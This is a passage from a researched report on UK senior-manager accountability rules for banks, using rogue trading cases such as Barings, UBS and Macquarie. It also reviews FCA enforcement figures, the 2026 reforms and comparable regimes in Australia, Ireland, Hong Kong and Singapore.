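The manual lists 18 considerations that may help decide what was reasonable. Many concern whether the manager understood the business, asked for an explanation when something looked odd, and got an independent opinion on matters outside their expertise. Others concern delegation, clear reporting lines, handovers and how quickly the manager dealt with known problems. The FCA also considers the size and complexity of the business, and how long the manager had been in the job.

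One item, which fits the Leeson and Adoboli cases, covers managers who "inadequately monitored highly profitable transactions", unusual transactions, or individuals who contributed a large share of a business's profit. A manager can therefore be held accountable for failing to monitor a successful trader adequately, which helps to offset the incentive to leave the trader alone when the manager's bonus depends on that trader's results.

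Ignorance does not necessarily protect a manager under this test, because the FCA considers what the manager should have known as well as what they did know, and failing to find out can itself be the fault. But the regulator must still establish what a competent person would have asked and when, and the FSA lost its case against Pottage on this point.

### The offence of causing a bank to fail

The 2013 Act also created a criminal offence for senior managers of banks. It applies when a manager takes or agrees to a decision, or fails to take available steps to prevent one, while aware that it may cause the institution to fail. The manager's conduct must fall far below what could reasonably be expected, and the decision must cause the institution's failure. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

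The Commission had recommended a wider offence of reckless misconduct that could also cover serious harm to customers. It admitted that convictions would be hard to secure, but its members hoped that the possibility of prison would make executives more careful.

The offence is unlikely to matter in a rogue trading case. Société Générale and UBS did not fail, so nobody there could have committed it. Barings failed, but a prosecutor would have had to prove that an executive knew a particular decision might destroy the bank, and the managers who sent cash to Singapore believed they were funding a low-risk business.

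### The dispute over the burden of proof

Parliament originally gave regulators a stronger power than the duty of responsibility. The Commission had recommended that, after a regulator had successfully taken action against a bank, the senior person responsible should face a fine or ban unless they could show they had taken all reasonable steps. Under the 2013 Act, a senior manager was guilty of misconduct if the bank broke a rule in their area, unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps (FCA, *Financial Conduct Authority confirms approach to improving responsibility and accountability*). Lawyers called this the reverse burden of proof or the presumption of responsibility.

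The reversed burden of proof never took effect. On 15 October 2015, less than five months before the start date, the Treasury announced that it would put the burden back on the regulators. Parliament made the change in May 2016, in the Act that created the duty of responsibility.

Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, defended the removal of the reversed burden of proof in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015). He said the substance of the regime would stay the same, because senior managers would still answer for what happened in their areas. He mainly worried that the reversed burden would lead executives to collect proof of their own diligence. Bankers were already asking him whether a risk committee or a written policy would count as a reasonable step. He also expected lawyers to challenge the rule under human rights law, and did not want a successor to have to tell Parliament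 that it was unusable.

The Treasury also thought the reversed burden would be disproportionate for the much smaller firms to which it was extending the regime, and for credit unions, where volunteers often do the senior jobs. The Chancellor, George Osborne, said that applying it only to banks would have created "a bit of a dog's breakfast", according to Central Banking's *UK's Osborne defends 'middle way' struck by BoE bill*.

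Some members of the House of Lords objected on principle. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL] Debate* (2015), the Bishop of Southwark argued that the reversed burden went against the presumption of innocence and would set a bad precedent for other industries. He wanted regulators to prove a breach "beyond reasonable doubt", which is the standard for criminal trials. A regulator seeking a fine or ban only has to show that misconduct was more likely than not. Lord Garel-Jones, a Conservative, said he had heard that senior foreign bankers might refuse to move to London, but he gave no figures.

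Lord Sharkey, a Liberal Democrat, made the most detailed case for keeping the reversed burden, in Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL]* (2015). He said that regulators had always been able to identify the directors and department heads in charge but lacked evidence, so executives could escape by saying "I didn't know". He cited Tracey McDermott, a senior enforcement official, who told the Commission in 2013 that the standard of evidence was the main obstacle to sanctions. A bank controls its own records and can pay for long legal defences, while the FCA has far less money. Sharkey also said that Barclays had sent staff out to buy a safe for incriminating documents.

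Sharkey replied to the argument about legal tradition that Parliament had reversed the burden in many other laws, including the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The parallel is close, because an employer accused under that Act of failing to take reasonably practicable precautions has to prove that it took them, even though the case is criminal. This makes the human rights objection look weaker than Bailey feared, at least for civil fines and bans. Sharkey also said that small firms' difficulties justified separate rules for them, but did not justify relaxing the rules for large banks.

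Lord Turnbull, who had sat on the Commission, nevertheless supported the government. He thought that giving each executive a defined responsibility mattered more than the burden of proof, because it ended the excuse that a failure was somebody else's job. Mark Garnier, another former member, told the Commons that banks were now complaining that the replacement was more onerous, according to Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [Lords] Debate* (2016).

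Turnbull and Sharkey were talking about different excuses. The statement of responsibilities works well against "it wasn't my job" but much less well against "I didn't know", because the regulator still needs evidence of what the manager was told and how they reacted. The burden of proof matters mainly when records are thin, because the side that bears it then loses. Reversing the burden would therefore have given executives a stronger reason to keep records than the present rule does.

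Bailey was probably right that many of those records would have been produced for show. But his objection also applies to the replacement, since a compliance department can turn the FCA's 18 considerations into a checklist just as easily. Sharkey had the better argument about how to win cases against senior managers. It is harder to say whether the reversed burden would also have made them supervise better, because it was replaced before anyone could test it.

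### An example: a hidden loss of £1.5 billion

Suppose that in January a trader at a large UK bank starts hiding losing positions behind false trades. The bank finds out in October, and closing the positions costs £1.5 billion. Before then, the desk's reported revenue rises fivefold, and the back office keeps finding unexplained amounts but accepts the trader's explanations. In March, internal auditors report that alerts about cancelled trades do not reach supervisors. On 1 April, a new head of markets takes over all of the bank's trading.

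The trader has committed fraud and will probably face prosecution. The trader's immediate boss had the best chance to notice, but is too junior to be a senior manager, so the duty of responsibility does not apply. The FCA could still discipline the boss under the general conduct rules, and the bank could refuse to renew the boss's certificate.

Several senior managers would then have to answer for their own areas. The exact division depends on the bank's map, but it might look like this:

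| Senior manager | Evidence that would help to clear them | Evidence that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Head of markets | Asked why revenue had risen, and had people outside the desk check the answer | Praised the results and accepted the desk's explanation |
| Chief operating officer (back office) | Made staff report large or repeated discrepancies, and followed them up | Told staff to clear discrepancies quickly, and never asked how many came from one trader |
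| Finance director (daily profit and loss) | Refused to leave disputed amounts out of the results | Let junior staff leave them out at the trader's request |
| Chief risk officer | Monitored the full size of trades as well as net positions | Relied on net limits after warnings that they hid large trades |
| Head of compliance | Checked the trader's answer to a query from an exchange | Forwarded the answer unread |
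| Head of internal audit | Tested whether the alerts worked before closing the March finding | Closed it after reading a memo |
| Chief executive | Pressed for overdue repairs and paid for them | Cut the back office while trading grew |

The loss alone does not prove misconduct by any of the senior managers. To act against the head of markets, the FCA would first have to show that the bank broke a rule, for example by failing to run adequate risk controls over the desk. The unexplained amounts and the broken alerts would be good evidence of that. Even if the bank had settled, the head of markets could still dispute that it broke a rule.

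The FCA would next have to show that the head of markets was responsible for the desk during the breach. The statement of responsibilities should establish this for the period from 1 April. The previous head would have to answer for January to March, and for whether the handover included the audit finding.

The next issue would be whether the head of markets took reasonable steps. A tribunal might forgive a new manager for missing the problem in April. By July, with revenue up fivefold and an audit finding still open, a competent person would probably have asked for an independent check. If the head of markets ordered one and the trader deceived the reviewers with forged documents, the FCA would probably lose, as the FSA did against Pottage. If the head of markets only sent an email to congratulate the desk, the FCA would have a strong case.

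If a risk committee discussed the discrepancies in August and concluded that no money was at risk, as one at UBS did, each senior manager present would have to show care in contributing to that decision. A manager who had asked to see the underlying trades would be in a better position than one who had said nothing.

The burden of proof would matter most for the chief operating officer, who says he phoned the head of the back office twice about the discrepancies, though neither of them kept a note. Under the 2013 Act, he would have had to persuade the regulator that he made the calls, and could easily have failed. The FCA now has to show, under the present duty, either that he probably did not make them or that two phone calls were not enough. Its best evidence would be the monthly reports he received afterwards, if they showed the unexplained amounts still growing.

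## Enforcement of the UK regime, and a rogue trader at Macquarie

UK regulators have seldom used the SM&CR to punish senior managers. Between 2017 and 2024 the FCA opened 68 investigations and issued final notices to only two people. When a trader at the London branch of Macquarie, an Australian bank, hid his losses for 20 months, the FCA fined the bank and banned the trader but announced no action against any manager. In April 2026 the government and the regulators began to cut back the regime, aiming to halve the burden on firms.

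### How many senior managers the regulators have punished

Most of the published figures come from the FCA's answers to freedom of information requests. Law Gazette (2020) reported 19 investigations between the start of the regime and February 2019, nine of them still open. By September 2020 the total had reached 34, according to Money Age's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020). The FCA had closed 11 of those without action and one with a fine. The figure of 68 comes from City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* (2024), which also reported that 33 investigations were still open.

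The most detailed answer, the FCA's *Reference Case Number*, gives yearly totals up to part of the way through 2024:

| Year | Investigations of senior managers opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 |
| 2024 (part) | 1 | 16 |

In two of the 32 closed cases, the FCA dropped the SM&CR allegations before they closed. Of the other 30, 28 ended without formal action and two (about 7 per cent) ended in a fine or public censure. Across all its enforcement work, the FCA took action in 42 per cent of the cases it closed in 2024/25 and 56 per cent in 2025/26, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026). The gap is very wide, though the comparison is rough because the overall figures count operations, which may involve several people or firms.

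Senior managers are also a small part of the FCA's caseload. HSF Kramer (2024), a law firm, compared the 23 open cases with 336 investigations into individuals of all kinds. The FCA has since opened senior manager cases at a faster pace. Another law firm, Ashurst, found that it opened seven between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them into chief executives.

Few of these cases are about poor supervision. Of the 23 investigations open in 2024, 14 mainly concerned the person's own conduct, such as their honesty, misleading statements or fraud against consumers. Only six came under "senior manager failings" or "systems and controls", the headings closest to failed oversight. The best-known penalties show the same imbalance:

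| Senior manager | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays (2018) | £642,430 | Tried to identify a whistleblower |
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB (2023) | £81,620 | Did not properly oversee a supplier |
| Paul Steel, financial adviser | £850,000 and a ban | His role in a scandal over advice to steelworkers about their pensions |
| Jes Staley again (2023, reduced in 2025) | About £1.1 million and a ban | Approved a misleading letter to the FCA |

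Abarca's penalty was the only one for failing to supervise other people's work. The PRA imposed it alone, though the regulator had acted with the FCA in the first case against Staley.

No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone with the criminal offence of causing a bank to fail. Few UK banks have failed since 2016.

### Jes Staley and the Barclays whistleblower

In June 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter about a senior employee it had recently hired. The letter criticised the hiring process and the role of Staley, who had been chief executive for about six months. He thought the letter was an unfair personal attack and asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it. Compliance staff told him he should not do this, and the search stopped. In July he came to believe the matter had been settled and asked the team to try again. The team sought help from a US law enforcement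 agency but never identified the author. In early 2017 the board learned what had happened, after another employee raised concerns.

The FCA and PRA fined Staley in May 2018. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence by not keeping out of the investigation, since the letter concerned him personally. They did not find that he lacked integrity, so he could stay in his job. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000.

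The regulators described this as their first case under the senior managers regime. Lawyers who spoke to the Law Gazette thought that description overstated the regime's role, and one said it "really was a whistleblowing case". They had a point, because Staley had given the order himself. The regulators did not need a statement of responsibilities to connect him with it, nor did they need to argue about what he ought to have known.

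The case better illustrates how a chief executive can get around a check on his own conduct. A whistleblowing channel protects people who report their superiors, but the staff who run it and the investigators who could identify the whistleblowers work for the chief executive. At Barclays, the security team carried out his second request even though compliance staff had objected. The fine came nearly two years later.

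In October 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles. It said he had recklessly approved a letter from Barclays to the FCA that contained two misleading statements about his relationship with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley took the case to the Upper Tribunal, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reported. In June 2025 the tribunal upheld the ban and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

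### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a UK retail bank, used to rent its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB and planned to move it to a new system that Sabadell's subsidiary SABIS would build and run. TSB moved its customers over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but the new system failed, and many of its 5.2 million customers could not use their accounts properly. TSB did not return to normal until December. In 2022 the two regulators fined it £48.65 million.

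Abarca was the senior manager responsible for TSB's computer systems and its contract with SABIS. The PRA fined him in April 2023 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure TSB met the PRA's outsourcing rules. Before the move, SABIS had confirmed in writing that it was ready. But SABIS depended on dozens of subcontractors, and parts of the confirmation only set out what SABIS expected them to do. The PRA concluded that Abarca should have questioned this and made sure that TSB reassessed SABIS's abilities when the original timetable slipped.

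Abarca's case is the clearest example so far of what "reasonable steps" requires. He had asked for an assurance and received one, but the PRA expected a competent person in his job to test it. By the same standard, accepting a star trader's explanation for a jump in profits without testing it would count against a head of markets. John Pottage, who won his case against the FSA, had looked for problems himself and acted on what he found.

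Abarca settled in return for a 30 per cent discount on his fine, so no tribunal examined the PRA's reasoning, and another executive could still argue that the standard is too strict. His fine was less than 0.2 per cent of the bank's, although it probably harmed his career more than his finances.

### A trader's false trades at Macquarie

Travis Klein joined Macquarie as a graduate in Sydney in 2017 and moved to London the following year. He traded derivatives on freight, iron ore, steel and coal, on a desk that also covered metals. In June 2020, after his freight losses grew, his supervisors told him to reduce his risk and stop taking on more for two weeks, which the desk called being "benched". According to the FCA, Klein thought the market was too thin for him to reduce his risk within days. He accepted that he could have done it within weeks, but he did not want to disappoint his supervisors.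 On 17 June he began recording false trades that made it look as if he had followed the instruction, and he kept recording them to hide his losses.

At first Klein entered false trades, left each one open for several days and then cancelled it. The back office compared the bank's records with the exchanges' every evening, so these trades showed up as discrepancies. In late July he began giving his false trades future clearing dates and repeatedly postponing them, because the comparison left out trades that had yet to clear. A back-office employee had mentioned this gap to him in a chat on 16 June, as a way to avoid discrepancies on trades that would reach the exchange late.

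Klein recorded 426 false trades in 20 months. On 23 February 2022 he closed and reopened one of them, which caused a limit breach in a routine risk report. He admitted the fraud at a meeting the next day and resigned. Macquarie lost about $57.8 million when it closed his real positions. Macquarie (2024) stresses that the firm itself detected and reported the trading, and the FCA gave it credit for cooperating.

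The loss was about one-fortieth the size of UBS's and did not affect customers or markets. But the method was familiar, because Kerviel at Société Générale and Adoboli at UBS had also put later dates on false trades.

### The checks that failed, and the warnings beforehand

Four separate checks could have exposed Klein. The FCA found weaknesses in all of them.

When reviewing daily profit and loss, finance staff had to investigate backdated trades only if their net effect on profit was more than $50,000. Two weeks before his first false trade, Klein asked them what the threshold was, and they told him. He then created false trades that offset each other, which kept the net effect below the threshold. When he needed an adjustment, he often contacted junior staff privately. On 23 November 2021 he made more than $50 million of backdated changes. He blamed them on an error in a closing date,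 and nobody questioned this.

In the evening comparison with the exchanges, staff had to use their own judgement about which discrepancies to pursue. In July 2020 they noticed that several of Klein's trades had no match on the exchange and raised this with one of his supervisors, but nobody followed it up. By November 2021 at least one employee knew that Klein was putting future dates on certain trades.

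Klein was responsible for 9,269 (70 per cent) of the 13,311 cancelled, changed or backdated trades on his desk between June 2020 and December 2021. Supervisors received a weekly report with thousands of lines but read only the summary at the top. Until May 2021 the summary left out exchange-traded futures. After that, the system automatically marked them as explained because the evening comparison was supposed to cover them.

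An independent team was supposed to check the market prices Macquarie used to value its positions. Some of the team took brokers' quotes directly from Klein without verifying them. He falsified at least 46 of the 73 quotes he supplied.

Each of these failures corresponds to part of the 2010 European guidance, and several had occurred at UBS. The third is especially discouraging because the two controls depended on each other. The report on changed trades excluded futures on the assumption that the evening comparison would catch any problem, but the evening comparison excluded trades with future dates. A manager looking at either control alone could have thought the risk was covered.

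Macquarie knew about many of these weaknesses before Klein recorded his first false trade. Two external reviews, completed in December 2019 and January 2020, had criticised its controls against unauthorised trading. One was a "skilled person" review, which a regulator can require a firm to obtain from outside experts. In February 2020 the bank's internal auditors found similar gaps, including that the bank did not analyse trends in cancelled trades.

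The bank set up a project called Papa to make the repairs, but gave it few dedicated staff and no clear terms of reference. Internal auditors did not begin a formal review of its progress until September 2021, and they reported in January 2022, a month before the fraud came to light. The FCA concluded that Macquarie would probably have caught Klein much earlier if it had carried out the recommendations. At Barings, Société Générale and UBS, auditors had also pointed to weak controls before the banks discovered their losses.

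### Who was punished at Macquarie

In November 2024 the FCA fined Macquarie £13.0 million. It calculated the penalty in four steps:

1. It took 15 per cent of the desk's London revenue of £65.3 million during the fraud, which gave £9.8 million.
2. It reduced this by 5 per cent, to £9.3 million. Macquarie's cooperation outweighed an aggravating factor, which was that regulators had warned firms about unauthorised trading in two newsletters in 2008.
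3. It doubled the result to £18.6 million, because it thought the smaller sum would not deter Macquarie or other firms.
4. It took off 30 per cent because Macquarie settled early.

Macquarie's fine came to more than a quarter of its trading loss, while the FSA's fine on UBS was about 2 per cent of that bank's loss. In the FCA's *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures* (2024), its joint head of enforcement, Steve Smart, told other firms that "risk can come from within".

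The FCA publicly censured Klein for acting without integrity and banned him from regulated financial work. It would have fined him £72,600 after a discount, but he showed that any fine would cause him serious hardship.

The FCA announced no action against any senior manager. Macquarie reduced the profit share of several senior staff after its own investigation, as UBS had withheld bonuses in 2011. In both cases, senior staff answered to their employer rather than the regulator, even though the UK had introduced an accountability regime in the thirteen years between them.

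The FCA would have had a reasonable case. Slowness in fixing known problems counts against a manager, and the bank had three sets of findings and an unfinished project. Some senior person must have been responsible for that project or for leaving it without an owner. The regime also covers the UK branches of overseas banks, so Macquarie's Australian base would not have exempted its London managers.

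The managers, however, could have argued in their defence that they had obtained independent reviews and started a repair programme, and that Klein deceived staff with false quotes and explanations. Klein also traded from London while recording trades in a Sydney book, which may have made it less clear who was responsible for supervising him. After losing to Pottage, the regulator had reason to be cautious. The loss was also small for a bank whose London branch had assets of £24.3 billion. Still, if a regulator takes no action against managers over a 20-month fraud that exploited known weaknesses, managers of other trading desks are unlikely to fear being held responsible for one.

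The case also casts doubt on certification, because the check could not reveal dishonesty that the bank had not yet found. Klein was a certified employee from December 2018 until he resigned, so Macquarie presumably certified him as fit and proper at least once while he was falsifying its records.

### The reforms of 2026

The government and both regulators want to reduce the regulatory burden of the SM&CR by 50 per cent. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) argues that ten years of experience have shown that several of the legal requirements are costly and do not further improve governance or conduct.

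The first phase began on 22 April 2026, when the FCA and PRA changed the rules that they could alter without a new law. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) covers all firms in the regime, and the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) covers the banks and insurers that both bodies regulate. The main changes, most of which took effect two days later, include:

- When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. Previously it had to obtain the approval within that time.
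- Firms have up to six months to tell the regulators about changes to statements of responsibilities and to their responsibilities maps.
- Firms no longer have to certify one person for several overlapping roles, which should remove about 15 per cent of certified roles.
- Firms can make the annual fit and proper check part of an employee's ordinary appraisal.
- Former employers should answer requests for regulatory references within four weeks, down from six.

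HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), a law firm briefing, adds that anyone filling in for a senior manager during the 12 weeks must follow the senior managers' conduct rules. This matters for rogue trading because Kerviel built his first large position while his desk had no permanent manager.

The second phase goes much further and needs an Act of Parliament. The government wants to remove the certification regime from the law so that regulators can replace it with lighter rules. It would let firms appoint some senior managers and notify the regulators afterwards. It would also repeal the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities, and the duties to train staff in the conduct rules and report breaches of them. The regulators could put their own versions in their rulebooks.

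These changes are in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. The Lords sent it to the Commons on 15 September, and it had reached the committee stage there by late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). In July the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote in its *SMCR+ View* (2026) that people expected the bill to become law by the end of the year.

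The regulators did not wait for it and on 22 October published proposals to end formal certification for about 139,000 people (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Firms would still have to check that these employees were suitable. For most staff below senior manager, a firm would report a disciplinary case only if it ended in dismissal or a final written warning. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to introduce the new rules in the second half of that year.

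### Less paperwork or weaker accountability

The best argument for the reforms is that much of the work the regime requires achieves little. The FCA expects the October proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53 per cent of what the regime costs them, which implies a total annual cost of roughly £430 million. A significant majority of those who answered the Treasury's question on certification wanted it removed from the law. Large firms described making thousands of assessments a year, and several said that the certificate had become a formality, a view that Klein's case supports.

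A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. UBS's rogue trading loss in 2011 was about £1.5 billion. If rogue trading were the only concern, the rules the regulators want to drop would have to prevent a loss of that size every six or seven years to justify their cost of £229.9 million a year. Nothing in the UK record suggests that they do. However, certification also covers staff who advise the public, and it may be more valuable there.

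Supporters also point out that the main threat to executives would remain, because senior managers, including those a firm appointed by notification, would still be subject to the duty of responsibility and their own conduct rules. In a statement from the FCA (2026), David Bailey of the PRA said the reforms would let firms "focus on what matters most". The statement's case for speeding up approvals is less convincing, because the FCA already decides 94.7 per cent of applications within two months.

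Opponents are fewer, but the FCA itself acknowledges one of their concerns, that less oversight could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. A small minority of respondents told the Treasury that certification makes people below the top level feel responsible for their conduct, and that removing it would produce uneven standards, particularly at smaller firms. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that some unsuitable people could reach senior jobs if regulators no longer vetted them first.

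Two of the changes could matter on a trading floor. One gives banks six months to report new responsibilities. UBS discovered Adoboli's fraud about five months after it moved his desk to a new supervisor. Under the new rule, a bank could make a similar change and uncover a fraud before it had to send the FCA an updated map. The FCA would then lose an early chance to notice any confusion over who was in charge.

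The other is the narrower reporting of discipline. A trader who repeatedly breaks limits may receive only a first warning, and under the October proposals the regulator would usually not hear about it. Several such warnings from one desk would give a supervisor reason to visit.

On balance, the case for dropping annual certificates is strong, but the case for giving regulators less information is weaker. Reports of disciplinary action and changes of responsibility are among the few signs of trouble a regulator can see before a loss. They also take little effort to send, because a bank should already have the information.

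### Deterrence or disuse

Few penalties could mean that the regime has frightened managers into behaving well, or that regulators do not use it. Mark Steward, then the FCA's head of enforcement, anticipated the first explanation in April 2016, when he said that if the FCA did its job well, "enforcement cases should get smaller rather than bigger". Lawyers told the Law Gazette in 2020 that senior managers had become more careful about supervision and were keeping much fuller records of their decisions. Most managers say the same in surveys. One of the lawyers, Chris Brennan of White & Case, thought conduct had improved dramatically, but attributed most of the improvement to the aftermath of the financial crisis.

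Mark Turner of Kroll, a consultancy, told City AM that long investigations can damage careers without evidence of wrongdoing, and that the legal fees can exceed the eventual penalty. These harms add to the deterrent, but imprecisely, because they affect careful and careless managers alike.

The first evidence of disuse is the FCA's own caseload. The FCA investigated dozens of senior managers but took no action in nearly all the cases it closed. The average time from the start of an investigation to a formal recommendation for action rose from 33.6 months in 2016/17 to 50.8 months in 2018/19. An unnamed lawyer told the Law Gazette that the FCA had opened more cases than it had the resources to run. Jonathan Cary of the law firm RPC thought the FCA was reluctant to pursue senior managers at large firms, especially the big investment banks.

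The FCA has since dealt with its backlog mainly by closing cases. It dropped 91 investigations of all kinds without action between March 2023 and March 2025, according to FStech's *FCA ‘closes 100 investigations’ without taking further action*. The regulator now intends to open fewer investigations and finish them faster. Susan Hawley, who runs the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, told City AM that it was "still dropping the ball".

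The direct financial threat to any one executive is tiny. Staley's two fines and Abarca's total about £1.8 million over ten years, or roughly £60 a year for each of the about 3,100 senior managers at banks and large investment firms. That figure leaves out bans, lost bonuses and ruined careers, which matter more to a well-paid banker. It also averages over thousands of people whose departments never had a serious problem. A manager deciding whether to challenge a profitable desk should care about the chance of a sanction if the desk turns out to be hiding something.

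The record better supports disuse than deterrence as the explanation for the lack of penalties against senior managers. If deterrence were the reason, there would be few serious failures. But regulators found serious failures at both TSB and Macquarie and penalised both firms. One senior manager paid £81,620 over the failures at TSB, and the regulator announced no penalty against a senior manager over those at Macquarie. Some managers may have avoided penalties because they had taken reasonable steps, but the public cannot tell how many because the FCA does not normally explain why it closes a case.

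Managers may nonetheless have become more careful after 2016 because they expected the regulators to be tougher than they turned out to be. Any such effect would weaken as executives and their lawyers learned how rarely an investigation ends in a penalty. The investigations of senior managers that the FCA opened in 2024 and 2025 could restore some of the threat, but only if they lead to penalties for poor oversight.

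## Executive accountability rules in Australia, Ireland, Asia and the United States

Other countries borrowed from the UK regime while UK regulators were punishing few senior managers. Australia, Ireland, Hong Kong and Singapore now expect financial firms to name the executive in charge of each important function. Their rules differ mainly in the consequences that executive can face. The US has no such regime, but it requires the heads of brokerage firms to sign a yearly statement about their trading controls.

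### Australia: a wider duty and deferred pay

Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) followed scandals over poor financial advice, mishandled insurance claims and improper fees. It applied to the largest banks from July 2018 and to other banks a year later. *Bills Digest No. 70, 2017–18* (Hawkins and Portillo-Castro, 2018), a briefing for the Australian Parliament, describes how BEAR adapted the UK model. Banks had to register their directors and top executives with the bank supervisor, APRA, and give each of these "accountable persons" a statement of their responsibilities.

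A UK regulator using the duty of responsibility must first prove that the bank broke a rule. Australia's BEAR instead required executives to take reasonable steps to prevent anything that would damage the bank's prudential standing, which broadly means its financial soundness. If a rogue trader had lost enough to weaken the bank, APRA would not have needed to prove that the bank had broken a rule. A loss like the $57.8 million at Macquarie's London branch would probably have been too small to damage the bank's prudential standing.

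BEAR also made executives who shared a responsibility jointly answerable for it, whereas the UK judges each one separately. Joint responsibility makes it harder for managers in a matrix structure, like the one at Barings, to say that a missing check was a colleague's job. But executives may reasonably object to answering for a colleague's lapses, and a Senate committee urged the government to reconsider whether it needed the provision.

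APRA could disqualify an executive without first going to court, but the executive could ask a court or tribunal to review the decision. Another parliamentary committee complained that the bill shifted part of the burden of proof onto the accused in some circumstances, and removed protections against self-incrimination. APRA received A$4.2 million over four years to run the regime, enough for at most six extra staff in any year.

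The biggest addition was a requirement that banks hold back part of each executive's variable pay, mostly bonuses, for at least four years, unless APRA agreed to a shorter period. The UK also makes large banks defer bonuses, but under separate pay rules. Australia's current law sets the minimum deferral at 40 per cent of variable pay, with an exemption for small amounts.

The frauds of Jérôme Kerviel, Kweku Adoboli and Travis Klein each lasted about three years or less, so with a four-year deferral period, the bank could still have cancelled a manager's deferred pay from the first year of the fraud when it found out. A bank can also cancel deferred pay much faster than a regulator can complete an investigation.

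Suppose a head of markets earns a bonus of A$1 million every year, and after four years the bank is holding A$1.6 million in deferred pay. Suppose also that challenging the most profitable desk would cut this year's bonus by A$200,000, while an undetected fraud would eventually cost the manager all of the deferred pay. On pay alone, the challenge is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above one in eight. Few managers think a star trader is that likely to be a criminal, so deferral mainly influences those who already have a reason for suspicion, such as an unexplained discrepancy or a warning from auditors.

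The Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) replaced BEAR for banks in March 2024 and extended to insurers and pension funds a year later. APRA runs it jointly with ASIC, which regulates companies and financial markets. FAR also requires executives to take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of certain financial laws, which brings it closer to the UK regime. Regulators can seek a fine from an executive who was involved in the firm's own breach, but not from one who only failed in these duties.

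Australia is also reducing paperwork. In November 2026, APRA and ASIC dropped two reporting requirements for the regime's roughly 4,500 accountable people (Martin, 2026, *APRA and ASIC scrap two FAR reporting requirements*). The executives' duties stay the same, but firms' accountability maps no longer have to show who reports directly to each executive. Regulators lose little useful information for a rogue trading case, because the traders and their immediate supervisors usually sit several levels below those direct reports.

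### Ireland, Hong Kong and Singapore

Ireland passed its Individual Accountability Framework in March 2023, after banks had wrongly denied cheap mortgage rates to more than 40,000 customers, 99 of whom lost their homes. Until then, the Central Bank of Ireland could punish an individual for a firm's breach only if it showed that the person had taken part. *Banking on cultural change* (2023), an article on the new law, explains that this protected executives who took care not to know what their staff were doing. The new duty of responsibility closes that gap. It works much like the UK's and has applied to about 150 firms since July 2024.

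Ireland covers every non-executive director, while the UK covers only those with a post such as committee chair. Hong Kong and Singapore exclude all non-executives on the grounds that such directors do not make day-to-day decisions. The Irish approach probably adds little against rogue trading, since non-executives are the furthest from the trading desk and depend on what managers and auditors tell them.

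Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission introduced its Manager-in-Charge rules in 2017. Each securities firm must name a manager for each of eight core functions, including risk management, finance and information technology, and send the regulator an organisation chart. Hawkins and Portillo-Castro note that the rules were meant to clarify how existing disciplinary powers applied to senior managers, without creating new powers. By the end of March 2018 firms had named about 10,600 people, according to *Individual Accountability Regimes*, a comparison PA Consulting wrote for the Swiss government. Banks must separately tell the Hong Kong Monetary Authority whom they appoint to certain management posts.

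Singapore, where Nick Leeson hid his losses, issued accountability guidelines that took effect in September 2021. They describe five outcomes that firms should achieve, one of which is that senior managers are responsible for the actions of their employees. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) does not enforce the guidelines directly, but it may rate a firm that ignores them as a higher risk.

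| | Legal force | Who is covered | Sanctions on individuals | Pay at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (BEAR 2018, FAR from 2024) | Law | Directors and senior executives of banks, insurers and pension funds | Disqualification; fines for involvement in the firm's breach | At least 40 per cent of variable pay, deferred for four years |
| Ireland (2023) | Law and regulations | All directors and senior executives of about 150 firms; conduct standards for other staff | Fines of up to €1 million; disqualification | No rule in the framework; EU pay rules apply to banks |
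| Hong Kong (2017) | Regulator's rules, backed by existing law | Managers of eight core functions at securities firms | Public censure, fines, and temporary or permanent bans | No rule in the regime |
| Singapore (2021) | Guidelines | Senior managers and major risk-takers at firms with 50 or more employees | None under the guidelines; MAS can use other laws | "Appropriate incentive structures", with no fixed share |

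All four regimes make it harder for managers to claim that a failure was somebody else's job. Hong Kong's does this with little effort from the regulator, which only has to collect names and organisation charts. Ireland's duty of responsibility and Australia's deferred pay rules do the most to counter the excuse "I didn't know". An Australian board can reduce a manager's bonus for failing to ask questions, even if a regulator could never win a case against that manager.

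Supervision from abroad is a further difficulty. Managers in London oversaw part of Leeson's work in Singapore, and Adoboli's desk in London had a supervisor in New York. Hong Kong lets a firm name a manager based abroad, and PA Consulting found that most regimes cover some executives overseas. A regulator may struggle to collect a fine from someone in another country, but it can refuse to approve them for the job and act against the local firm.

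*Banking on cultural change* argues that sanctions alone are unlikely to change how bankers behave. It recommends making banking more like a profession, with training and standards that bankers help to write, so that they feel pressure from their peers as well as from the regulator. Peer pressure might help a junior employee challenge a star trader, but it can also discourage such challenges if, as at UBS, some control staff hope to become traders.

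### Certification in the United States

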